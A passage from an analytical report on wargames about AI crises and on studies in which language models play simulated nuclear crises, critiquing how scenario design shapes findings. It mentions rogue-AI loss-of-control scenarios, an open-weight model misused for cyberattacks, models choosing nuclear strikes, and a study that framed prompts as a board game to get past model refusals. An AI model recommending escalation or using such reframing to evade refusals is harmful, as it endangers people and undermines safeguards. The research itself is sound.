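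The team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios by the time the first of these reports came out. Girven, a member of the team, describes the growing collection as an empirical base for understanding how people reason about AI policy, and says its aim is "not prediction but preparedness". RAND plans to look for needs that recur across scenarios. This is a better test than counting how often a need recurs in repeats of one scenario, because a request that participants make in both a virus scenario and a cyberattack scenario is less likely to come from the details of either. Officials who have rehearsed several crises are also less likely to prepare for only one, as Britain did with influenza.

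The totals will still depend on which scenarios RAND writes and how often it runs them. For example, a wish to judge an AI system's abilities quickly appears in both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, and in both scenarios the designers left the government poorly informed about an AI. The need may well be real, but the best evidence for it would be an inventory of what the government can do now, which can be compiled without an exercise.

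Comparing exercises from different decades is harder still. In 1995 players broadly agreed that shutting down infrastructure would not work as a defence. In 2025 all four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from attack. Officials may have changed their minds as more machines came online, or an AI that spreads by itself may call for a different defence. But the 2025 scenario also described the government as considering a shutdown, so the designers could have prompted the change.

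### What nobody can learn from the second turn

A fixed story is a good way to expose gaps in authority, like the officials' confusion over signatures in the ministry's invented exercise. It can also expose missing information, for example if nobody in the room has a list of the most vulnerable power stations.

The exercise cannot show whether a response would work, because the designers write the later events before any group meets. If one group isolates every suspect data centre in the first turn and another waits for more intelligence, both then hear that the AI has spread around the world. The first group may conclude that isolation failed, and the second may blame its delay. The risk of a wrong lesson is greatest at the end, when the facilitator asks players to evaluate their first decisions. They have seen what came after those decisions and could easily mistake it for a consequence.

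Many players concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues report that the reason was how far the AI had spread in the scenario. Anyone who repeats the conclusion without giving that reason is presenting an assumption of the scenario as a finding.

RAND wrote the ending in advance, which is more honest than overruling results that the players had produced, as the organisers did at Midway's rehearsal and in Millennium Challenge 2002. RAND's exercises had no result to overrule, and RAND does not report that any response succeeded. Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view and their list of capabilities incomplete. They say it is unclear how a loss of control over AI might happen, and that they emphasised it because the harm could be very large.

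They also plan to run the scenario again with some of the capabilities that players asked for, such as rapid identification of the attacker. If the new groups are much quicker to abandon plans to confront China, that would be good evidence that the information changes decisions. Only technical trials could show whether anyone could obtain that information within a week, because in the exercise the designers would supply it.

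### FlowGPT and three European cabinets

RAND Europe organised a second series in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each of the three sessions.

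The crisis concerns FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has the government's public backing and money. In the first turn, criminals use it for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government can still pressure the developer. In the second turn, the government loses that leverage when a competing model appears with the same abilities, few safeguards and open weights that anyone can download and run.

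RAND's summary says that six issues dominated the discussions, but it lists seven.

| Issue | What the scenario supplied | Source of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| When cyberattacks become a national crisis | Criminals using FlowGPT for attacks on a large scale | Mostly from the players |
| How to act against a national champion | State backing for FlowGPT's developer | Prompted |
| How to manage risks that the state cannot measure | A government that depends on the developer's own assessments | Prompted |
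| How to prevent misuse of open-weight models | An open-weight rival in turn 2 | Prompted |
| How to protect critical infrastructure | Cyberattacks | Prompted, but the proposals came from the players |
| How to use the crisis to improve institutions | No inject on this subject | Probably from the players |
| Which countries to share intelligence with | Threats that cross borders | Partly prompted |

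These judgements are less certain than those about Robot Insurgency because the summary does not list the facilitators' questions. The facilitators could have asked directly about issues that the players seem to have raised themselves.

The most interesting result is the officials' uncertainty about the threshold for a crisis. The organisers had written a crisis and put the players in a cabinet to deal with it, yet the players spent time debating whether it was one. They might have to make the same judgement in office. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted governments to agree in advance on what would trigger a national response. The proposal is reasonable, but no group had such triggers, so the sessions could not show that they save time. An exercise with a fixed story would be well suited to testing this. RAND could give half of the groups a set of triggers and measure how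 long each group argued before acting, without needing to know whether the action worked.

Other advice depends more on the scenario's plot. Participants suggested that public funding would give a government leverage to demand information from an AI developer. That helps a country that funds its own developer, as the one in the scenario did, but is much less useful to a country whose banks and hospitals buy their AI from abroad. This leverage also had limits in the second turn, because a government has no contract with people who download the open-weight rival.

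### The sponsors' own documents

The European scenario drew on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. Two of the organisations behind the exercise had close ties to the report. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, chaired it, and the UK AI Security Institute provided its secretariat.

This was probably an improvement on the usual practice, in which a designer invents the threat, because a sceptical official could look up the evidence for each assumption and dispute it. But if the officials' worries match the risks described in the review, their agreement is not independent support for it, because their scenario drew on it. Participants also asked for independent technical capacity to evaluate AI, which is the UK institute's own line of work. They may have been right to ask, but a group whose scenario included a competent government testing team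 would provide a better test of that need, because its members could discover that they needed something else more.

RAND started the Robot Insurgency study itself, paid for it with its own income and gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, and states that donors have no influence over findings. An earlier RAND paper on the "urgent need for contingency plans", by Joel Predd, one of the study's four authors, is more relevant to the conclusions than the donors are. Smith and colleagues cite it and begin from the view that the United States will mostly develop its policy on general AI by responding to crises, and should therefore prepare plans now. Players who then faced a crisis without a plan said they wanted one. Predd may be right, but the exercise adds little support to his argument, since almost anyone in that position would say the same.

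The 1993 Air Force study shows that a sponsor's interest in a study does not settle whether its findings are biased. Of the 239 participants, 32 came from the Air Staff, more than from any other part of government. Players wanted ways to destroy a small enemy nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. In a final chapter on the implications for the Air Force, Millot and colleagues inferred that air power was "uniquely suited" to the missions involved, which pleased the client. But they also reported a finding they would have left out if they were merely flattering the sponsor. Many participants saw no net benefit in a large US nuclear arsenal, just as the Air Force was becoming the only service with a full range of nuclear delivery systems.

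A sponsor can also narrow the findings openly. In 1995 the Pentagon asked RAND to consider defence against network attacks and, as far as possible, to avoid America's own offensive capabilities. Molander and colleagues compared this to discussing missile defence without mentioning one's own missiles. They chose a Persian Gulf scenario over a conflict with China partly because players would be less tempted to discuss attacking. Readers of the report know about this restriction, so the absence of offensive options from its recommendations should not mislead them.

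### Private exercises at AI companies

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026), Curi reported for Axios that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event. They expect the event to be large, and most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. The headline uses RAND's phrase, but nothing in the article suggests that the companies use RAND's method.

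An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed part of this, saying that teams discuss a range of possible scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and do not treat them as inevitable. The statement does not mention a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. The rest of the account comes from Curi's reporting, which does not include the number of sessions, the players, the rules or the conclusions.

The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut down AI but would struggle, partly because the economy now depends heavily on AI investment and anyone can already download capable open-weight models. They mainly plan how to educate members of Congress quickly, because the companies want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

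If a company told a Senate committee next year that its exercises show a shutdown would fail, the senators would want to know whether anyone played Congress, and whether that person had a real chance to design a shutdown that worked. If the scenario stated that open-weight models made a shutdown useless, the failure was an assumption. The senators would also want to know whether the company had rehearsed preventing the attack or only explaining it afterwards. None of this information is public, and the company would have sponsored, designed and played the exercises and written them up itself. Its claim about shutdowns could still be true, but the senators would have to judge it on other evidence.

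Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. They may know something about their own models that justifies this. People who spend their working days imagining such an event may also come to think it more likely, as Carroll's students did after imagining an election result. Written estimates from before and after the exercises would help separate the two explanations, if anyone has collected them. By October 2027 it will be clear whether the event happened, but not whether the exercises improved or worsened the forecasts.

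The companies have good reasons for some secrecy. An exercise may reveal a weakness that criminals could use, and executives will admit more to colleagues than to legislators. A private session can work well for a team that wants to find out who would call the power companies. Even a more open exercise may leave outsiders with little to examine. In June 2024, federal officials, AI companies and security firms jointly simulated an attack on an AI system. Participants told reporters afterwards that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Outsiders would need to see the scenario to judge whether the simulation supported that conclusion.

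## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Outsiders can examine almost nothing of the AI companies' private exercises, but they can examine nearly all of a game in which AI systems play every side, because a computer stores each move and the reasoning generated before it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now play out whole crises against each other in text. In one study from February 2026, they generated about 780,000 words of reasoning about nuclear war, and the study's author put the results online. Headlines called the models bloodthirsty. Specialists still disagree about why the models escalated, and some suspect that the game itself caused them to.

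### An early experiment

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that another model served as umpire and described the consequences of each decision.

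All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful moves were still more common than hostile ones and nuclear strikes were rare. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

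### How Payne's games worked

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Their makers have since replaced all three models. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two sides are loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has more nuclear warheads, and State Beta has a much larger army and a leader known for dramatic gestures. On every turn, each model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next move, announces an intention, and then chooses an action, which may differ from what it announced. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The models are given descriptions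 of the options but not the numbers that Payne uses to rank them.

The side that chooses the higher-ranked action gains territory, and the wider the gap between the two actions, the more it gains. A lead of five points wins the game outright. If both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, the game ends in mutual destruction, but a side that chooses it alone can win.

Payne also included accidents. Any action at or above a nuclear warning has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going wrong, depending on how high the model rated the risk of miscalculation. When one does, the computer replaces it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident is told it was accidental.

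Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. Most ended early, after 11 turns on average. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games, usually without using nuclear weapons, but won six of its eight games with deadlines. On the last turn of one contest over mineral deposits, it chose a nuclear strike, and its reasoning included the phrase "there is no future turn to recover". Players of Intelligence Rising faced a similar incentive in the final round, when they never delayed deploying an AI system.

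The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also used more alarming scenarios. In one, each side was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the government faced overthrow and was advised that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when no deadline was enforced. That comparison is better evidence that the deadline mattered, because the story stayed the same, but he gives no figures for it.

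### What the 95 per cent counts

Payne sorts nuclear moves into four levels. Each model's percentages are out of the 14 times it played a side, with a game against itself counted twice.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Either side in a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| "Tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
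| Strategic threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% | Three times in all |

The famous 95 per cent figure in the second row (20 of 21 games) counts any game with a move ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of those moves are only threats. In one, a state targets the enemy's cities and demands surrender. In the other, it prepares a strategic strike and issues a last warning. A game in which nobody went further than such a threat would still count as nuclear use.

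Payne reports three cases in the tournament where a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. So at most three of the 20 games involved threats alone, and at least 17, or 81 per cent of all games, involved an actual strike. The headline figure may be somewhat too high, but nuclear use was common in these games.

Some of those strikes may have been accidents. Moving tactical weapons towards the front was three steps below using one, so an accident could turn the deployment into an attack. The table's percentages do not separate accidental strikes from deliberate ones.

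The accident rule matters most for all-out war, which occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice, when random accidents built into the game escalated extreme moves it had chosen. In one game it chose the last warning, and an accident raised this by one step. In the other it chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident raised them by the maximum of three steps. Payne explains this clearly in his text, but in some footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, and anyone who quotes those footnotes will repeat the mistake.

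The figure also counts games, not moves. Payne lists 28 moves at or above the level of a limited strike that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had made another such move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 moves, or 11 per cent. An average game contained about 31 moves. If each move had an independent one-in-ten chance of being nuclear, 96 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear move (1 − 0.9³¹). Moves in a crisis are not independent, but a model can choose nuclear weapons fairly seldom and still use them in almost every long game.

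### From the paper to the headlines

Transcend's *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (2026) reports that the models "chose to use tactical nuclear weapons in all but one game". It adds that the researchers did not instruct the models to escalate or to win at all costs. That is strictly true of the general instructions, but telling a model that hesitation means total annihilation is a strong hint to do so.

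The same article stresses that no model ever surrendered or made meaningful concessions. Payne, too, found this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggested that training might make models unable to give in. His rules offer a simpler explanation, because a side that concedes loses territory to any opponent that acts more forcefully, and the models could see the territorial balance after every turn. However, the models chose 45 times to return all their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which most diplomats would regard as de-escalation.

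Even careful readers misreported Payne's paper. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, a commentary defending Payne against the headlines, Panda and Reddie (2026) write that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games. Payne reports that at least one side did so in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent. Panda and Reddie also say he hypothesised that RLHF makes models keen to escalate, but he mainly uses RLHF to explain why GPT-5.2 held back. That explanation fits the result from Rivera's model without RLHF.

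### Three explanations for the escalation

Payne emphasises the models' own dispositions. He calls Claude a calculating hawk, Gemini a madman and GPT-5.2 a Jekyll and Hyde. His best evidence is that different models behaved differently in the same scenario. In a test of alliance loyalty, Claude and Gemini reached the level of strategic threats and finished in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The shared scenario cannot explain that difference, but it could still have made all the models more aggressive.

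Panda and Reddie look for an explanation in the texts that models learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy mostly analyse threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to end a nuclear war early or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. Training data drawn from public documents will therefore contain many more threats than doubts. Their explanation is compatible with Payne's account, since it suggests where an aggressive disposition might come from. Panda and Reddie consider it plausible but have not tested it.

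*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests a third explanation, that the game's objectives cause the escalation. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. They had expected their own AI players to use nuclear weapons, but the players did not.

League and Dawson's game places two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a long-standing border dispute. The players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. In the first set-up, both sides chose their own goals, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

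This order of events suggests that the objective was the deciding factor. A player without a set aim can treat a return to peace as success, but one that must settle the dispute on its own terms fails if the border stays where it is. The rule also removes the compromises that Blue might have accepted.

League and Dawson ran each set-up only a few times and say that this cannot settle the question. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a handful of runs may differ by chance. They don't say whether Red kept its new weapons in the third set-up. If it did, the objective may lead to nuclear use only when one side has such weapons. Their game also differs from Payne's in at least its objectives and menu, and they don't know which difference matters.

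They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of one model, varying only those two features. If the objective is responsible, earlier studies will have measured the effects of the game's design more than the models' own tendencies. The models still wouldn't be safe as advisers, because governments in a crisis usually have objectives, and a model that recommends nuclear weapons whenever someone tells it to prevail would be dangerous.

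### Two larger tests

Two studies from August 2026 used many more runs, though of much simpler games. The first was *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, in which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 situations written by experts. Half of the situations concerned escalation in a crisis and offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country the model was advising, added sentences to some versions, and asked every question five times with the options in random order. This produced about 380,000 answers.

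The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of their answers about escalation, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Asking the same question again often changed the answer. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

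Wording had a smaller effect than one might expect from Payne's scenarios. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear threats and strikes rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. Changing the country had a larger effect, with the models recommending a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference may reflect prejudice in the training texts or real differences in the countries' policies, which the benchmark cannot separate.

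Adding these results to League and Dawson's comparison gives a rough idea of what is still missing.

| | Players write their own moves | Players choose from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| No aim set by the designers | League and Dawson's first two set-ups: no war | Jensen and colleagues: nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| The designers say what a side must win or must not lose | League and Dawson's third set-up: nuclear use | Payne: nuclear use in at least 17 of 21 games |

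The pattern fits the idea that objectives matter more than the list of available actions. But the entries differ in many other ways. The benchmark consists of single questions with no opponent, whereas Payne's players had many turns to escalate. If a player had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each move, a 31-move game would have a 47 per cent chance of including it.

The list of options a model is given also affects its answers. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. In those 12, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with force held in reserve. A player in Payne's game could announce conditions but had to pick one listed action.

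The second August study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), shows what models recommend when the designer makes nuclear use the best move. A model advises Alpha, the only state with nuclear weapons, in a contest with Beta over an invented resource. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and that Beta cannot retaliate, and it never mentions civilians or ethics. The first nine rounds have already taken place, and the model chooses only the tenth and last move. Launching guarantees victory at no risk. Touchent presents this as a board game because several models refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

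Three models appeared in both August studies. The table compares how often they chose nuclear use in the benchmark's escalation questions with how often they launched in Touchent's English games.

| Model | Benchmark | Alpha losing | Even contest | Alpha winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Under 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Under 2% | 100% | 83% | 100% |

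GPT-5.2 always launched nuclear weapons in Touchent's even contest in English but almost never did in the benchmark, so neither result describes the model apart from the game. Dispositions still matter, because Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in Touchent's even contest in English. But they may not carry over from one game to another. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained, while an older version of Claude was hawkish.

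Touchent built the game to study language. Launching was designed to be the best move, but this was true in every language, so it does not matter for that purpose. When Alpha was winning anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English games and in none of the Japanese ones. To rule out a flaw in the translation, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese.

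This gives some support to Panda and Reddie. Japanese has many words connected with the victims of the atomic bombs, and Touchent suggests that reasoning in Japanese brings in associations from texts that use them. However, language made little difference to five of the nine models, so training texts cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment also shows how easily a prompt can change the result by accident. The earlier English games had not told Claude Sonnet to reason in English, and adding that instruction raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

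### Why a thousand runs can share one bias

A game with human players may take months to organise, while a computer can run a game between models hundreds of times in a few hours. Because models often change their answers, these repeated runs give a good estimate of how often a model chooses each option, which a single run can't.

They do not show whether that estimate is right for anyone else. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who rests a thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a very precise figure that is still too high. Suppose human leaders would escalate in 10 per cent of crises of a certain kind and a model does so in 40 per cent. If someone uses *n* runs of the model to estimate what the leaders would do, the expected squared error is

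bias² + p(1 − p)/n,

where the bias is 0.3 and *p*, the model's own rate, is 0.4. With 20 runs, the typical error (the square root of this) is 32 percentage points. With 1,000 runs it is 30. Fifty times as many games have removed almost none of the error, but a report based on 1,000 runs will look much more convincing.

League and Dawson found an extreme case in their Napoleonic wargames. A model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seems to have been reproducing the historical record, and more runs would have produced the same invasion.

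Using several models helps to reveal biases specific to one of them. It helps less with shared biases, which can arise because models from different companies learn from many of the same texts. Models can also respond in the same way to a scenario. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about Greenland's sovereignty, all eight models escalated more when the designers framed the situation around coercion. Averaging their answers would not remove that shift. The military organisation that kept counting the same experts' opinions had a similar problem.

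### Whether the games say anything about human leaders

Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat a game between models as a substitute for a wargame. They see wargames as a way to study how people think under pressure, so a game without people produces data about language models. League and Dawson agree that such games reveal little about how humans would fight, but they want to broaden the definition of a wargame to include any decision maker, because future leaders will probably work with AI advisers. The definition in *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) already allows this, since it requires only that participants' decisions influence future events. The definition matters less than the conclusions people draw from these games. A game between models can show how a model might advise a president, but not how the president would respond to the advice.

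Payne argues that models could become a powerful tool for exploring crises once researchers know where their reasoning does and doesn't match that of humans. He also reports that his games support Thomas Schelling's ideas about commitment and Herman Kahn's about escalation. That support is weak because, as Payne points out, the models were trained on strategic literature of this kind. A model that reasons like Schelling may be repeating him, much as players who have read *AI 2027* may act out its plot.

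Direct comparisons with people give reasons for caution. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had national security experts and language models play the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably. Lamparth and colleagues also note that early American attempts to replace human players with computer models led to more nuclear use. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with human results in four other crisis simulations.

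Even a model that matched human players perfectly might not match leaders, because, as Rubel observed, people are more aggressive in games than in life. No one can check a model's most important decisions against real ones, because no leader has ever had to decide how to continue a nuclear war between great powers. League and Dawson suggest testing models on historical crises and on games with a known best strategy, but they admit that neither would fully solve the problem.

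### Models as opponents and assistants

The case for using language models as players is strongest when nobody treats the results as a forecast. League and Dawson point out that human players also have biases, bad days and backgrounds that no designer can control. A designer can give a model the same briefing every time, or change one sentence and run the game again. If governments are going to consult AI systems in a crisis, it would also be a mistake to leave those systems out of the exercises.

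A model can also act as a practice opponent for human players. In *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), an AI system played Russia against people playing NATO in an Arctic crisis, and Wolfe found that it could sustain effective adversary behaviour. That is useful to a NATO team that needs something to react to, but it would be wrong to conclude that Moscow would make the same moves.

Panda and Reddie would rather use models to support human players, by writing scenarios, preparing answers to likely questions, helping umpires and sorting through notes. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* makes a related case, objecting that costly conventional games tend to start from a worst case in which every option leads to war, which skews the players' decisions. A model could cheaply draft a dozen different starting points, but many of them may also lead to war if its training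 texts are as full of threats as Panda and Reddie think.

Umpiring needs more care than they suggest. They write that none of these supporting tasks requires a model to simulate human strategic judgement, but an umpire's assistant that rates the plausibility of an unusual move has to judge how an enemy would react to it. A few seminars at the US Army War College tried using language models to speed up adjudication in academic year 2026, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026). A quick and reasonable ruling may be enough for a class, but in an exercise meant to inform policy, the ruling can determine the conclusion, as it did in the ministry's invented exercise.

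A commentary in Defense One (2025) argues that AI tools are fairly safe in games on familiar topics, because people can cross-check the results, and most dangerous in new games about poorly understood problems. Most exercises about advanced AI are of the second kind. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a program called Snow Globe to simulate a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. AI can handle every stage in Snow Globe, from preparing the scenario to analysing the game afterwards. If a ministry let one model do all of this, the scenario, players, rulings and report would all have the same bias, and no person would be there to object.

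## How to tell whether an exercise supports its lesson

A wrong lesson can arise when designers write an exercise, when people play it, when someone rules on the moves, when someone reports the result, or when outsiders read the report. The table shows the stage at which it arose, or could have, in eight cases.

| Exercise | Where the problem entered | What happened | Deliberate steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
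| Midway rehearsal, 1942 | Adjudication | Umpires cancelled a flank attack and cut the number of bomb hits | Yes, though the second ruling may have been justified |
| Millennium Challenge 2002 | Play, adjudication, report | Controllers restricted the opposing team until Blue could not lose, and officers then announced that the concepts had passed | Yes, in many small steps |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Design, report, reception | An assumed infection rate produced the death toll, which journalists printed as a result | No sign of it |
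| Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | Design, reception | Officials rehearsed only influenza, and outsiders could take the exercise itself as a sign of readiness | No sign of it |
| Intelligence Rising | Design, report | The rules rewarded racing, and the designers listed racing among their insights | No sign of it |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | Design, reception | The organisers set the pace of AI progress, and readers may treat a similar ending as confirmation of *AI 2027* | No sign of it |
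| RAND's Robot Insurgency | Design | Facilitators asked about several of the needs that players then named | No sign of it |
| Payne's nuclear games | Design, reception | Briefings penalised backing down, and headlines blamed the models | No sign of it |

People can draw the wrong lessons from a study even when it is carefully reported. War on the Rocks noted that Payne's study was more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it, yet commentators drew two sweeping, opposite conclusions from it.

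Deliberate steering mostly happened during play, when the people in charge disliked the result of a player's move and changed it. Someone present usually knew and later said so, as Okumiya did about the dice and Van Riper did about his orders. Honest errors were mostly made before play began, and they drew few complaints because the organisers had not overruled anyone. Dark Winter's players, for example, could hardly object to an infection rate that the designers had not shown them.

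The organiser's intent doesn't affect whether the lesson holds. The million deaths in Dark Winter followed from an assumption, just as Blue's victory followed from the orders given to Red. But intent does affect how far a reviewer should trust the rest of the report. An organiser who changed one result to please a sponsor may have changed others, so the reviewer needs the original record. An organiser who made an honest mistake will usually explain the assumptions when asked.

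Some cases fall between deliberate and accidental bias. The officers who restricted the opposing team in Millennium Challenge may have thought each step harmless. Goldblum and Reddie warn that the white cell, the group that rules on moves, could in the worst case push a game towards the outcome a sponsor wants. It can also do this without meaning to.

The table is poor evidence that AI exercises are more honest than military ones. It includes the AI exercises because their organisers published something about how they worked. An organiser who had steered a private session would have little reason to publish anything, and the two military cases became notorious only because people who were there described them.

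Six tests can help a reader or reviewer judge whether an exercise supports its lesson. Anyone with the exercise's materials can do two of them, which are to check whether the lesson was built into the set-up and to count the runs. The other four need more work or the organisers' help.

### Look for the lesson in the set-up

Readers can check each lesson in the exercise's report against the rules, role descriptions and injects. A lesson that already appears in them is an assumption, however often it came up in play.

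Payne, for example, reports strong support for the theory that rising powers take risks and declining powers fight to keep their status. But the models' instructions already contained the theory's predictions. In every game on this theme, the models argued that they had to act before an opportunity closed, and one wrote in its reasoning that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The declining power also read in its briefing that backing down would set off a cascade of challenges around the world.

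An assumption in the scoring is harder to spot. In Payne's game, a threat to destroy cities gained much less territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. A side that planned to make such a threat therefore had a reason to use a tactical weapon first. The models could not see the scores, so this rule may have had little effect on their choices, but it could still have affected who won.

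Some results clearly come from the players. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) gave some teams in a crisis game a way to hack the network that controls the enemy's nuclear weapons, and told the others that they had no access to it. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without the hack still put one in their plans for the second scenario. This contradicted their briefing, so their faith in hacking did not come from it. But many players also wrote about the importance of a port that the booklet mentioned and the presenters never did, so a few words in a briefing can evidently shape a plan.

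A lesson that fails this test may still be true. The designers of Intelligence Rising rewarded racing because they had reasons to expect it from real companies. A reader should judge those reasons and ignore how many games ended in a race.

### Change one assumption and run again

If a lesson seems to depend on an assumption, the way to test it is to change only that assumption and see whether the lesson still holds. A new calculation is enough if a formula produced the result, as with Dark Winter's death toll, but if the result came from people's decisions, the organisers need new players, because the original ones already know how the scenario unfolds.

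Experimental wargames do this systematically. Schneider and colleagues ran theirs twelve times over two years, in places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a state whose nuclear-armed neighbour had seized a region. The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings, in which the team had a hack into the enemy's nuclear network, a weakness in its own network, both, or neither.

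The game suggested that the hack was more dangerous than the weakness. Many specialists had expected the reverse, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons might fire them early. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, after a full invasion, 21 per cent of the teams with only the hack and 11 per cent of those with both used them, and none of the rest did. Running only the version with both features would not have shown which one mattered.

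About nine or ten teams used nuclear weapons in all. If the hack made no difference and half the teams had it, the chance that all nine would come from that half is about 1 in 500 (0.5⁹). The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to about three teams and could easily be luck.

Even a very large experiment can leave a question unanswered. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) report on 425 three-player online games of SIGNAL. In 216 of them, two of the players had low-yield and other specialised nuclear weapons as well as the ordinary kind. In the other 209, they had only the ordinary kind. The results imply that someone used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of games in each group. But if the rate without the extra weapons was exactly 73 per cent, the rate with them could have been anywhere from about 64 to 81 per cent.

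Reddie and Goldblum also gave 208 survey respondents similar choices. The extra weapons raised the share who recommended nuclear use from about a third to more than 60 per cent. Most of the support for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely therefore came from the survey, and a reader who saw only the survey would have drawn a much stronger lesson than the game supports.

SIGNAL also shows roughly how much a last move matters. Excluding the final round lowers the rate of nuclear use in the games with ordinary weapons from 73 to 61 per cent. In about one game in eight, someone first used a nuclear weapon in the final round. Some of those strikes might have come anyway if play had continued, but a single game could not have revealed the pattern.

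### What a controlled comparison costs

Comparing versions of an exercise takes many runs. Each version needs roughly 4/*d*² runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two rates near one half. Detecting a difference of 50 percentage points therefore takes about 16 runs of each version, and detecting one of 20 points takes about 100.

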